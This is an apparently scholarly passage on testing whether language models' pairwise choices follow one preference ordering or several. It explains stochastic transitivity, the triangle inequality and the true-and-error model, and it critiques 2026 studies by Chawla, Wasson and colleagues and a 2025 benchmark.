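They also measured the gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. GPT-4.1 scored higher, which they interpreted as a deeper change in its internal principles. But the measure gives more weight to shifts that start from an extreme, so the higher score doesn't support that reading. A fall from 95% to 75% scores nearly three times as high as a fall from 60% to 40%. GPT-4.1 may have scored higher only because its answers to the general questions were more one-sided.

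Some of the deviations can be explained without a change of principle. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also chose to swerve an autonomous car away from five pedestrians when this would kill one other person, but not when it would kill two. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a switch from utilitarian to deontological ethics, but a single rule gives the same answers: swerve only if this saves more than three times as many people as it kills. That rule permits killing one person to save five, but not killing two. In its explanation, GPT-4.1 did object to deliberately targeting new victims, but a fixed penalty for active harm would also fit that objection.

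In other cases the general question and the scenario are about different things. One general question is whether *people* put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner. In the scenarios, the model is told that it is Peter or Kate and must choose between two candidates. GPT-4.1 answered yes to the general question. It chose the more attractive candidate as Peter and the higher earner as Kate. Its answer about people in general doesn't commit it to either choice.

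The difference between Peter's choice and Kate's is more revealing, because the two have the same looks and income and are offered the same two profiles. No single ordering of the profiles explains both choices. When asked to justify Kate's choice, GPT-4.1 cited compatibility and didn't mention gender, so its stated reasons don't reliably show what changed the answer. But the model may have been using a stereotype to predict what a woman called Kate would choose, in which case the ordering belongs to the character it was playing.

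The guiding-principle account would be easier to test if the principles were specified in advance. A scenario that activates a principle should shift many choices at once, all in the direction the principle favours. The shift towards the Global South in the vlog scripts fits this prediction a little, since a group of countries moves together. But when Trhlik and colleagues grouped countries by how similarly the models treated them, the groups changed from one context to the next. They also didn't reliably follow language, region or political alliances, so any principles behind these rankings aren't the obvious ones.

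## What each explanation predicts about choice probabilities

An explanation of inconsistent choices, such as Gu and colleagues' guiding principles, is testable only if some pattern of choices would contradict it. Only the sizes of the majorities can contradict a mixture of orderings. For example, with three items, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, the rival explanations differ in how often A must beat C.

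### One scale with equal noise

In the simplest single-ordering model, each item has an average utility, and each choice adds independent noise to every item's utility, drawn from the same distribution. The probability that one item beats another then depends only on the gap between their averages, and it never falls as the gap grows. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, neither gap is negative. The gap between A and C is the sum of these two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. The probability that A beats C is therefore at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities, a property called strong stochastic transitivity.

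This family includes the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstonian model with one variance for all items. In the earlier three-item example, win probabilities of 0.80 and 0.71 led to 0.92 for A over C. The strong form requires only that A beat C with probability at least 0.80, but this requirement holds whatever the shape of the noise, so a clear violation rules out the whole family.

Some other kinds of error make no difference. If the chooser tosses a coin for a fixed share of all answers, every win probability moves the same fraction of the way towards one half, and larger gaps still give larger majorities. A constant bias towards the first option also makes no difference once the researcher averages over both orders. A chooser who applies one ordering but slips on 10% of answers to every pair has win probabilities of 0.9 for all three pairs, which just satisfy the strong form.

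### One scale with unequal noise

The argument fails if some items are noisier than others. Take a Thurstonian model with means of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3:

- p(A,B) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.01 + 0.01)) = Φ(3.54), which is above 0.999
- p(B,C) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.01 + 9)) = Φ(0.17), or about 0.57
- p(A,C) = Φ(1 / √(0.01 + 9)) = Φ(0.33), or about 0.63

The strong form would require A to beat C more than 99.9% of the time. But C's utility varies so widely that the small difference between A and B hardly affects how often either one beats C.

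Weak stochastic transitivity still holds, because with normal noise the item with the higher mean wins at least half the time, whatever the variances. Majority preferences therefore follow the order of the means. A Thurstonian model also guarantees a slightly stronger condition, that the probability of A beating C is at least the smaller of the other two win probabilities, here 0.57.

Chawla and colleagues write that all models with independent, identically distributed noise, including Thurstone's, satisfy the strong form of stochastic transitivity. This is true of Thurstone's model when the variances are equal. But Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own standard deviation, so their model can violate the strong form even though it has only one scale. A violation is therefore evidence against Bradley–Terry but not, by itself, evidence of several orderings.

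### The limit on mixtures

A mixture of orderings can violate the weak form too, as the voting paradox shows. It can't produce every pattern, though. Consider three statements: A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. In any one ordering, at most two of them are true, because all three together would be a cycle. At least one is true, because if all three were false there would be a cycle in the other direction. The average over any set of orderings, with any fixed weights, must also lie between one and two:

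1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

Since p(C,A) = 1 − p(A,C), the upper limit is the triangle inequality,

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

The lower limit is the same inequality applied to the opposite cycle. A mixture therefore cannot produce a cycle in which all three win probabilities exceed two thirds. The voting paradox has a probability of exactly two thirds on each pair, which is the maximum for a cycle with three equal probabilities.

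Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser, whom the suspicious student considers switching to. This adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. No mix of orderings can produce these percentages, even though the majority choices form a ranking and make this adviser look more rational than the first, whose choices form a cycle. If 90% of the weight is on orderings that put the alumni centre above the library, and 90% is on orderings that put the library above the coffee shop, at least 80% is on orderings that do both. Those orderings all put the alumni centre above the coffee shop, so the adviser would have to choose it over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time. Walking to the nearest meeting place, which can explain the first adviser's cycle,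 therefore can't explain the second adviser's choices.

Win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55 break the inequality by more, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.55 = 1.25. The majorities still agree with the ordering ABC, but that ordering can explain these probabilities only if the error rate is 10% on two of the pairs and 45% on the third. These error rates are specific to each pair, and neither item-by-item noise nor a mixture can produce them.

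Such errors are plausible. Suppose a language model has a clear ordering, but always picks whichever option comes first when A meets C. Averaging over both presentation orders gives exactly 0.5 for that pair, and with 0.9 for the other two pairs the total is 1.3. A position bias on a single pair can therefore break the triangle inequality, although a constant bias on all pairs would not. Choosing at random on a few sensitive pairs would have the same effect. A violation is thus evidence against fixed-weight mixtures, but it doesn't show that the chooser has no ordering.

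### One-scale noise passes the same test

Both one-scale noise models also obey the triangle inequality. A Thurstonian chooser draws utilities only for the two items on offer, but because the draws are independent, its win probabilities would be the same if it drew a utility for every item each time and ignored the ones it didn't need. Each full set of draws puts all the items in order, so this chooser would follow an ordering picked at random with fixed weights, which is a mixture. The same argument works for Bradley–Terry, whose formula results from adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score.

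In the example with unequal noise, the equivalent mixture gives the ordering ABC a weight of about 0.57, CAB about 0.37 and ACB about 0.06. These weights reproduce all three win probabilities, and the triangle total is about 0.94. As in the AI citizenship example, the win probabilities alone aren't enough to tell which description is right.

Noise and multiple orderings can be hard to tell apart. Someone undecided between a week in Paris and a week in Rome will nearly always take Paris with free breakfast over Paris without it, but the breakfast hardly affects the choice against Rome. The probabilities might be 1 for Paris with breakfast over Paris without it, 0.55 for Paris without breakfast over Rome, and 0.57 for Paris with breakfast over Rome, which would violate the strong form of stochastic transitivity. We could describe this as one scale on which the values of the two Paris trips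 vary together, or as two orderings, one for a Paris mood and one for a Rome mood. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate correlated noise from several orderings without an explicit model of the correlations.

A chooser whose choices satisfy the triangle inequality may therefore have several orderings or one noisy scale. If the data also satisfy the strong form, the inequality adds no information. When A beats C at least as often as A beats B, p(A,B) − p(A,C) is zero or negative, so p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) can't exceed p(B,C), which is at most 1.

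The term "random utility model" has two meanings. Chawla and colleagues use it for a model with independent, identically distributed noise around one set of scores, which implies the strong form. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use "general random utility model" for any joint distribution of utilities without ties, which is equivalent to a mixture of orderings. The same data can therefore reject the narrow model and fit the broad one. The terms "single-ordering model" and "mixture of orderings" avoid this ambiguity.

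### More items, and averages of averages

Regenwetter and colleagues explain that, with forced choice and up to five items, some mixture of orderings reproduces all the win probabilities if every trio satisfies the triangle inequalities. Five items form ten trios with two inequalities each, so there are 20 inequalities to check. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) use the same result in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* for language models choosing among sets of five gambles.

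With six or more items, a mixture must still satisfy the inequalities, but satisfying them no longer guarantees that a mixture fits. Wasson and colleagues compare seven moral principles, so they test for a mixture directly by listing all 5,040 orderings and having a computer search for weights that reproduce the 21 win probabilities. That wouldn't be feasible for the 50-item lists that Chawla and colleagues use, which each have more than 10⁶⁴ orderings. For such lists, checking the inequalities on all 19,600 trios can rule out a mixture but can't establish one.

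Researchers also have to decide what to average before testing. Any average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so pooling prompts or option orders can hide a violation of the triangle inequality but never create one. Pooling can, however, create violations of the weak form of transitivity. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one condition has win probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C, and another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0. The majorities follow the ordering ABC in the first condition and BCA in the second, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. The second condition also violates the triangle inequality, with a total of 1.1, which is evidence against a mixture, but the averages satisfy it with 0.85.

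### When "several orderings" explains everything

The triangle inequality depends on the weights being the same for every pair. If the weights can vary between pairs, two orderings are enough to explain any choices. For each pair, either an arbitrary ordering or its reverse ranks the chosen item higher, so we can say that the model uses that ordering for that pair.

Alphabetical order and its reverse can together account for GPT-OSS 20B's choices in the runaway car scenario. The first two choices (athlete over executive, executive over old woman) follow alphabetical order, and the third (old woman over athlete) follows the reverse. The same two orderings can fit any win probabilities if their weights can differ from pair to pair. For example, if the model chooses A over B 90% of the time, alphabetical order gets a weight of 0.9 for that pair. Even a cycle in which each option beats the next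 90% of the time fits perfectly. This satisfies the bare claim that the model has two consistent orderings and the situation determines which one applies, though nobody would accept it as an account of the model's values.

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, study the same problem for menus of any size. They look for a set of orderings such that every choice is the best available item according to at least one of them. With N items, N orderings always suffice, because each item can be at the top of one ordering, which then explains every choice of that item. They show that N − 1 are enough, and that as N grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need that many.

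Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, call the model non-testable because no choices could contradict it. Kalai and colleagues intended it as a measure of degree, in which an explanation that needs more orderings explains less. This standard is sensible for menus of many sizes but of little use for pairwise choices, where the number of orderings needed is always one or two.

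A small number of orderings isn't enough for a good explanation either. Kalai and colleagues discuss a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs, presumably because a restaurant that serves frog's legs can cook a steak. Two orderings explain this convincingly, but as they acknowledge, much of the appeal comes from the simple rule for when each ordering applies.

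They also consider someone who always takes the second-cheapest wine on the list. This person ranks the wines in only one way, by price. But if each choice has to be the best item in some ordering, explaining the choices from a list of N wines takes log₂N orderings, rounded up. A list of 16 wines needs four orderings, and none of them has to reflect anything the person values.

A researcher can make the claim of several orderings more specific in two ways. One is to state in advance what selects the ordering, for example by predicting one ordering for each task context. The pooled answers then depend on which pairs the researcher asks about in which context. Suppose a model ranks three countries ABC in news articles and CBA in Reddit posts. If the researcher asks about every pair equally often in both contexts, the pooled answers come from a mixture of the two orderings and must obey the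 triangle inequality. But if the A–B and B–C questions appear only in news articles and the A–C question only in Reddit posts, the pooled answers form a perfect cycle. Trhlik and colleagues avoided this by asking the model about every pair in every context.

The other way is to require the same weights for every pair, which leads to the triangle inequality. Tversky's employer violates this requirement by the largest possible margin, because the three answers never vary and the cyclic total is 3, against a limit of 2. Alcantud and colleagues add a similar restriction for choosers who may pick several items from a menu. They require the picks to include every voter's favourites and nothing else, so the chooser can't change which voters count from one menu to the next. This restriction is testable, because a chooser who accepts an item from a large menu must also accept it from any smaller menu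 that contains it.

### Tversky's gambles

Psychologists worked out most of these predictions while debating an experiment Tversky ran on people. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning. Someone who ignores such small gaps, as Tversky's employer ignores small gaps in IQ, would choose the larger prize between neighbours but prefer the 11/24 chance of $4 to the 7/24 chance of $5. Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to such cycles, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair. He found cycles in their majority choices and concluded that people can be systematically intransitive.

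Regenwetter and colleagues object that a majority cycle doesn't show that a person's preferences are intransitive, since a person with several transitive orderings can also produce one. They reanalysed Tversky's data with the triangle inequalities. Six of the eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one participant's violations were larger than sampling error would explain. The number of violations is a poor guide to how strongly they count against a mixture of orderings. One participant broke six of the 20 inequalities, but by small amounts that a person with a true mixture would match or exceed about a third of the time (p = 0.34). Another broke only one, but by an amount that such a person would match or exceed about a fifth of the time (p = 0.20).

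They then ran their own version with 18 students, without screening. Each student chose among Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Two of the 54 sets of answers, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are generally transitive but vary from one moment to the next.

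The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because noisy answers easily satisfy the triangle inequality. If all three win probabilities lie between one third and two thirds, no violation is possible. Someone with a true cycle and a 35% error rate on every pair would have win probabilities of 0.65 and still satisfy the inequality. One student in the study gave cyclic answers in 55 out of 200 trios, about the rate for coin tosses, without a statistically significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test detects 77% of violations on average, but that average covers violations spread across all possible win probabilities, many of them large.

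Later work has not fully settled the matter. *Risky decision making* reports that recent studies failed to replicate Tversky's pattern, and that a mixture of transitive orderings could have produced his data. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find that many individuals predictably violate the weak form. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a violation of the weak form doesn't rule out a mixture.

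### Several answers from one session

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, raises the more basic objection that win probabilities combine answers from different occasions, and so discard information about which answers occurred together. Birnbaum compares two imaginary people who answer all three questions in each of 100 rounds.

| Answers within a round | Person 1 | Person 2 |
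|---|---|---|
| Ordering ABC | 33 | 0 |
| Ordering BCA | 34 | 0 |
| Ordering CAB | 33 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle in the other direction | 0 | 34 |
| p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) | 0.66, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.66, 0.34 |

Person 1 is consistent in every round and Person 2 in none. Their win probabilities are almost identical, and both satisfy the triangle inequality.

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a round but can change between rounds. These preferences may or may not be transitive, and the person makes independent errors when answering. To estimate the errors, the researcher asks each question twice within the round. If the error rate for a question is e, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), because exactly one of them must be an error. Differing answers in 18% of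 rounds therefore imply an error rate of 10%. The researcher can then use the error rates to work out how often each true pattern, including the cyclic ones, occurred to produce the observed combinations of answers.

An example with invented data shows how much this can change the conclusion. Over 200 rounds, a person chooses A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 59.5%. The total is 1.99, just within the limit for a mixture, so the triangle inequality alone would suggest that transitive orderings are enough. But the person makes all three of these choices, which form a cycle, in 71 rounds, compared with about 55 if the choices were independent. The true-and-error model fits the data well if the person's true preferences are cyclic in 66% of rounds and follow the ordering ACB in the rest, with error rates of about 20%. Birnbaum found no mixture of transitive patterns that fits.

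The dispute is partly about whether people's answers are independent. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that each answer draws a new ordering, and they put other questions between repetitions to make this more plausible. Birnbaum found in their data that for 15 of the 18 students, rounds close together resembled each other more than rounds far apart. If answers were independent, 15 or more students would show this pattern only about 0.4% of the time. Birnbaum also objects that a mixture without errors is too easy to reject. If someone always picks A over B and B over C but mistakenly picks C over A 10% of the time, the triangle total is 1.1, above the limit of 1, and with enough data the violation will be statistically significant.

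However, the two sides mostly agree on the main point. Birnbaum thinks there is little evidence for the intransitivity that Tversky reported, and interprets most of the students' data as one transitive ordering plus error. In an earlier study of similar gambles, Birnbaum and Gutierrez had estimated that only about 1% of people were truly intransitive.

The usual experiment on language models can't provide this kind of evidence. Researchers normally ask each question in a separate call, so the model has no memory of the others. Song and colleagues did this to prevent one choice from influencing another. For fixed prompts, the answers are then independent, and their combinations contain no information beyond the win probabilities.

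Win probabilities alone can't distinguish some very different explanations. If every win probability is one half, the model may be choosing independently at random each time, or it may follow ABC half the time and CBA the other half. Asking all three questions in one conversation could distinguish these explanations, provided the model keeps to one ordering throughout. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of conversations, while the two orderings would produce none.

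The model can see its earlier answers and may make later ones consistent with them, so a model with no ordering at the start could form one during the conversation. Asking about pairs with no items in common reduces this problem. If a model follows either the ordering ABCD or DCBA in each conversation, choosing A over B should predict choosing C over D, though neither answer logically implies the other. Even then, the model might infer from its first answer what sort of character it is playing and answer the second question to match.

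### The explanations against the inequalities

In the table, "holds" means that the explanation guarantees the property for the true win probabilities. Observed shares can still violate it through sampling error. Data that satisfy all three properties are compatible with every row, so only violations distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | Weak form | Strong form | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
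| One scale, equal independent noise (such as Bradley–Terry) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One scale, unequal independent normal noise (Thurstonian) | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| One ordering, error rate below one half but different for each pair | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Mixture of orderings with fixed weights | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| One error-free ordering per task, every pair pooled evenly over tasks | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
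| The pair selects the ordering | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| No ordering | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

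## What transitivity tests find in language models

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models have one ordering or several. Chawla and colleagues reported violations of strong stochastic transitivity in nearly all their data and concluded that models have several orderings. Wasson and colleagues reported that a single ordering fits models' moral choices more often than a mixture of orderings does, though neither fits reliably. Song and colleagues had found hardly any violations with a benchmark they published in February 2025.

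### Measuring violations of the strong form

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four lists of 50 items, asking which person the runaway car should hit, which joke is funnier, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They rank each list by Borda count, an item's average win probability against the other 49. Then they take every triplet, with A ranked above B and B above C, and calculate

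deficit = max( max(p(A,B), p(B,C)) − p(A,C), 0 ).

If A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.7, the deficit is 0.2. The deficit is zero if A beats C as often as the strong form requires. The test statistic is the average deficit over all 19,600 triplets.

Even a perfect Bradley–Terry chooser would have an average above zero in a finite sample, because the formula counts shortfalls and ignores surpluses. The researchers therefore estimate how large a deficit sampling error alone would produce:

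1. They calculate the difference in Borda count for every pair.
2. They use isotonic regression to find the curve that best predicts the win probability from this difference without ever falling as the difference grows. The curve must give one half when the difference is zero.
3. They simulate 1,000 new sets of answers from the curve, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data, and calculate the deficit of each.

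The p-value is the share of simulations with a deficit at least as large as the one in the real data. The curve can have any rising shape, so the test doesn't assume the logistic formula.

Nearly every model and task failed this test when the researchers pooled all the answers. Pooling answers to different prompts can itself create violations, so they repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and option order. They report these eight tests for 27 combinations of model and task. All 216 results were significant at the 5% level, and most had the lowest p-value that 1,000 simulations allow.

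The table shows how far the deficit exceeded the simulated average. For each model and task, it uses the median of the eight conditions.

| Task | Smallest excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway car | 0.026 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 0.092 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Isotopes | 0.019 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 0.077 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Jokes | 0.011 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.058 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Cities | 0.0002 (Qwen 3.6 35B) | 0.063 (OLMo 3 7B) |

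Some of these violations are tiny, such as Qwen's excess of 0.02 percentage points on cities. The questions about cities and isotopes have correct answers, so violations don't necessarily involve values.

### What else could produce the deficit

The test rules out only a single utility with equal, independent noise, so Chawla and colleagues overstate their case when they say that no single utility, however noisy, can explain these results. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*, which they cite as an example of what they are testing, allows unequal noise.

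A few noisy items could produce deficits of this size even if the model has only one scale. In an extreme case, 49 of the 50 items have a clear order, and the last wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. Any triplet made up of the noisy item and two items from the same half of the ranking then has a deficit of 0.5. There are 576 such triplets, which bring the average deficit to about 0.015, more than the excess for GPT-OSS or Gemma 4 on jokes. Nine such items would give about 0.092, the largest figure in the table, though the excess would be somewhat smaller because the simulations have a deficit of their own.

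A test of weak transitivity would be more informative, because a Thurstonian model can't produce a true cycle of majorities whatever its variances. The paper's appendix mentions such a measure but gives no figures for it. The runaway-car cycle violates weak transitivity, and one of its majorities is large. But it is a single triplet chosen as an illustration, and some cycles will appear by chance among 19,600 triplets.

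A failure of the strong form is weak evidence of how common cycles are. The null is adapted from *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024), which splits the margins between items into a part that follows a ranking and a circular part. For example, the ranking part might put A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1 and A ahead of C by 2. A circular part of the same strength adds 1 to each of the first two margins and subtracts 1 from the third, making them 2, 2 and 1. This violates the strong form, but the order is still ABC. A cycle would require a circular part more than twice as strong as the ranking part.

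Position bias is another possible cause. Within each fixed condition, the same item of a pair always comes first, so the bias remains. Suppose a model prefers C to B by 1.5 in log-odds, B to A by 1.5 and C to A by 3, but also has a bias of 3 towards whichever option comes first. If A is listed before B and C, and B before C, the model chooses A over B 82% of the time, B over C 82% of the time and A over C 50% of the time. The deficit is 0.32, even though the model has a single ordering and a constant bias.

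Averaging over both orders would remove this violation. The main test does this, but it also pools the four prompts, which can itself create violations. Averaging the two orders separately within each prompt would exclude both explanations. Chawla and colleagues describe an order-averaged version of their data but give no separate results for it. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found strong position bias and poor transitivity together in earlier models, which suggests a link but doesn't show that one caused the other.

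The option labels may be a bigger problem. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for every prompt, order and repetition. If a model tends to favour A over Q, the item labelled A has that advantage in every answer about the pair. Averaging the answers wouldn't remove this bias, and because it would vary from pair to pair, it could produce cycles among items of similar value. The researchers mention a control for labels but didn't run it. Drawing new letters for every prompt would avoid the problem.

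### An approximation in the null

With equal noise, the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their underlying scores. The test uses the difference in their Borda counts instead. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that holds when the scores are close.

The approximation is needed only for the size of the differences between items, not for their order, since an item with a higher score never has a lower Borda count. Suppose 25 of 50 cities can be ranked so that each always beats the ones below it, and the other 25 are nearly tied. Two neighbours in the ranking differ in Borda count by 1/49, because their records differ only in the comparison with each other. Two of the nearly tied cities, one of which beats the other 54% of the time, also differ by about 1/49, because the better one also does about four percentage points better against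 each of the other 23. The win probabilities are 1 and 0.54, but the fitted curve has to give both pairs the same value.

This chooser satisfies the strong form exactly, but the simulations would contain the wrong amount of sampling error for it, so the test could be too strict or too lenient. This probably doesn't matter for the largest excesses in the table, but it might for the smallest. Running the test on simulated Bradley–Terry choosers with widely spread scores would show how often it wrongly rejects them. The paper uses simulated data to check its mixture model, but not this test.

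### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. There are six sets of seven situations, ordered by how severe human raters found them. Each model saw all 21 pairs from each set in both orders. Counting each order separately gives 12 choice sets per model and 60 in total.

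Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token of its reply, so the win probabilities have no sampling error. This method excludes models whose token probabilities aren't available, such as Claude, and it can't show what a model would choose after reasoning.

For each choice set, they checked whether the majority choices follow a single ordering, whether they do so with every majority at 90% or more, and whether any mixture of orderings reproduces all 21 probabilities. The table shows how many sets passed each test.

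| Model | Majority ordering | Decisive ordering | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

A pass rate of 36 out of 60 is much higher than chance. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, are transitive, so random choices would probably not have produced a single pass in 60 sets. In 15 of the 24 failing sets, only one of the 35 triads is cyclic. A single close pair can cause that, because the test treats a majority of 50.1% the same as one of 99%.

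GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both have a cycle among the same three situations: a staff member talking over the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product. In both models, the cycle runs in the same direction whichever option comes first, so a constant position bias is an unlikely cause. All four choice sets containing this cycle also fail the mixture test, so several orderings with fixed weights don't explain those sets either.

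### Why most choice sets fail the mixture test

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models are equivalent to mixtures, so each of the 47 failures also rules them out as exact descriptions of the probabilities. The unequal noise that could explain the results of Chawla and colleagues can't explain these 47 sets.

All 13 sets that pass also have a single majority ordering, so they don't show that several orderings are needed. The clearest evidence for several orderings would be a cycle of majorities that a mixture of orderings can reproduce, and none of the 60 sets has one.

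However, a set can fail the mixture test by a trivial amount. If a model chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% of the time and A over C 95% of the time, the triangle total is 1.03, just above the limit of 1. Few people would call those choices confused. At least three of the eight sets with a decisive ordering fail, although no triangle total in such a set can exceed the limit by more than 0.1. Wasson and colleagues report only whether each set passed, not how far it was from the nearest mixture, and their paper has an unfilled placeholder where the test's numerical tolerance should be, so it is hard to tell how many of the 47 failures are substantial.

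Position bias could cause larger failures, because each choice set uses one fixed order of options. The model with a push of 3 towards the first option has a triangle total of 0.82 + 0.82 − 0.50 = 1.14, so it would fail despite having only one preference ordering. The pass rates fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, whose rankings were the most stable when the option order changed, passed the mixture test in 10 of their 24 sets, and the other three models passed in 3 of 36. Averaging the two option orders within each severity level would remove a constant bias. The paper doesn't report the test on averaged probabilities, but anyone could run it on the released data.

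### Rankings that turn upside down

Reversing the order of the options changed a model's ranking or which triads violated transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. This figure includes small changes, such as two neighbouring principles swapping places. GPT-5.2 was unaffected in three of its six cases and DeepSeek in one.

The changes were much larger in the other models. Grok, Gemini and Llama 4 had a ranking in both orders in a total of five cases. In each case, one ranking was nearly the reverse of the other, with 17 to 20 of the 21 pairs switched. In one case, Grok ranked the violation of physical care worst in the original order and second from last in the reversed order.

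Gemini's original ranking at the fifth severity level is identical to GPT-5.2's, which changed only slightly when the order was reversed. A strong position bias would also switch most pairs, but Gemini's original ranking would then depend on which situation the researchers had put first rather than on what the situations were. The match with GPT-5.2 would be a strange coincidence unless the layout happened to follow the same ranking.

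If the answers "1" and "2" were matched to the wrong situations in some of the reversed runs, that would invert a ranking in the same way. Nothing in the paper indicates this mistake, but it is worth checking for because it would make these three models look far less stable than they are.

### Pooling can hide violations or create them

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 choice sets. Four of the five models then passed both the majority-ordering test and the mixture test, while Llama 4 still failed. The four had nearly identical rankings, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average passed the mixture test even though none of its 12 separate sets did.

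The researchers call this an aggregation artefact, which seems right for Gemini and Grok. Averaging a ranking with its near-opposite moves the win probabilities towards one half, where a mixture of orderings can reproduce almost any pattern, so we learn very little when the averaged data pass the test.

For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the same model's separate rankings. (The paper's text names GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but its tables show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking at the fourth severity level.) But an exact match is a strict standard when there are 5,040 possible rankings, and each of the three averages is only one or two swaps of neighbouring principles away from a ranking the same model gave. For DeepSeek, whose separate rankings are fairly similar, the average is a reasonable summary.

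The shared ranking may also reflect the particular situations more than the principles. At every severity level, human raters rated the violation of physical care as worse than the violation of loyalty, by 0.8 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale. A model that judged only how bad each situation was would tend to put physical care near the top and loyalty near the bottom.

Pooling can also create violations, as it does when the student combines the adviser's choices from different days. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test within each prompt to rule this out. In the mixture test, pooling can hide a failure but not create one, so failing the test on pooled data is stronger evidence than passing it.

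Averaging over option order removes something that shouldn't affect the answer, but averaging over the six severity levels combines different questions. A perfectly consistent chooser could rank the principles differently at each level because the situations differ.

### The 2025 benchmark

Song and colleagues tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of five gambles, including Tversky's. They presented the gambles in six formats, for example writing the chance of winning as 7/24 or as 29.17%. Each model answered every question 20 times, ten in each order of the options.

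The study used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, to compare weak transitivity and the mixture of orderings with an unconstrained model that allows any win probabilities. Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence against a transitive model, and ten of those were against the mixture. All 11 came from language models with chat or instruction training, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

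These almost perfect results are weak evidence of consistency because the researchers combined both option orders before testing. A model that always chose the gamble listed first would have had a win probability of one half for every pair and passed easily. A model that answered at random would usually have passed too. Models without chat training never failed, which could mean that they were more consistent or just that their answers were noisier.

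In most cases the mixture had a higher Bayes factor than weak transitivity. This isn't evidence for several orderings, because when the data fit both models, the one with narrower predictions gets the higher Bayes factor. With five gambles, about 12% of all possible sets of win probabilities satisfy weak transitivity, but only about 5% can come from a mixture. Data that clearly satisfy both conditions therefore give a Bayes factor of about 20 for the mixture and about 8 for weak transitivity, even if the chooser has only one ordering.

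### How both 2026 results can be true

Suppose a model answered like the second adviser described by Regenwetter and colleagues, choosing A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.7. Chawla and colleagues would record a deficit of 0.2 and treat it as evidence against a single ordering. Wasson and colleagues would record a majority ordering, ABC, and a failed mixture test. The same answers would support the main finding of each paper.

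The findings appear to disagree because "a single ordering" has two meanings. Chawla and colleagues reject a single ordering with equal noise for every item. The 36 of 60 moral choice sets that fit a single ordering do so in a sense that only requires the majority choices to follow one ranking and lets the error rate differ from pair to pair.

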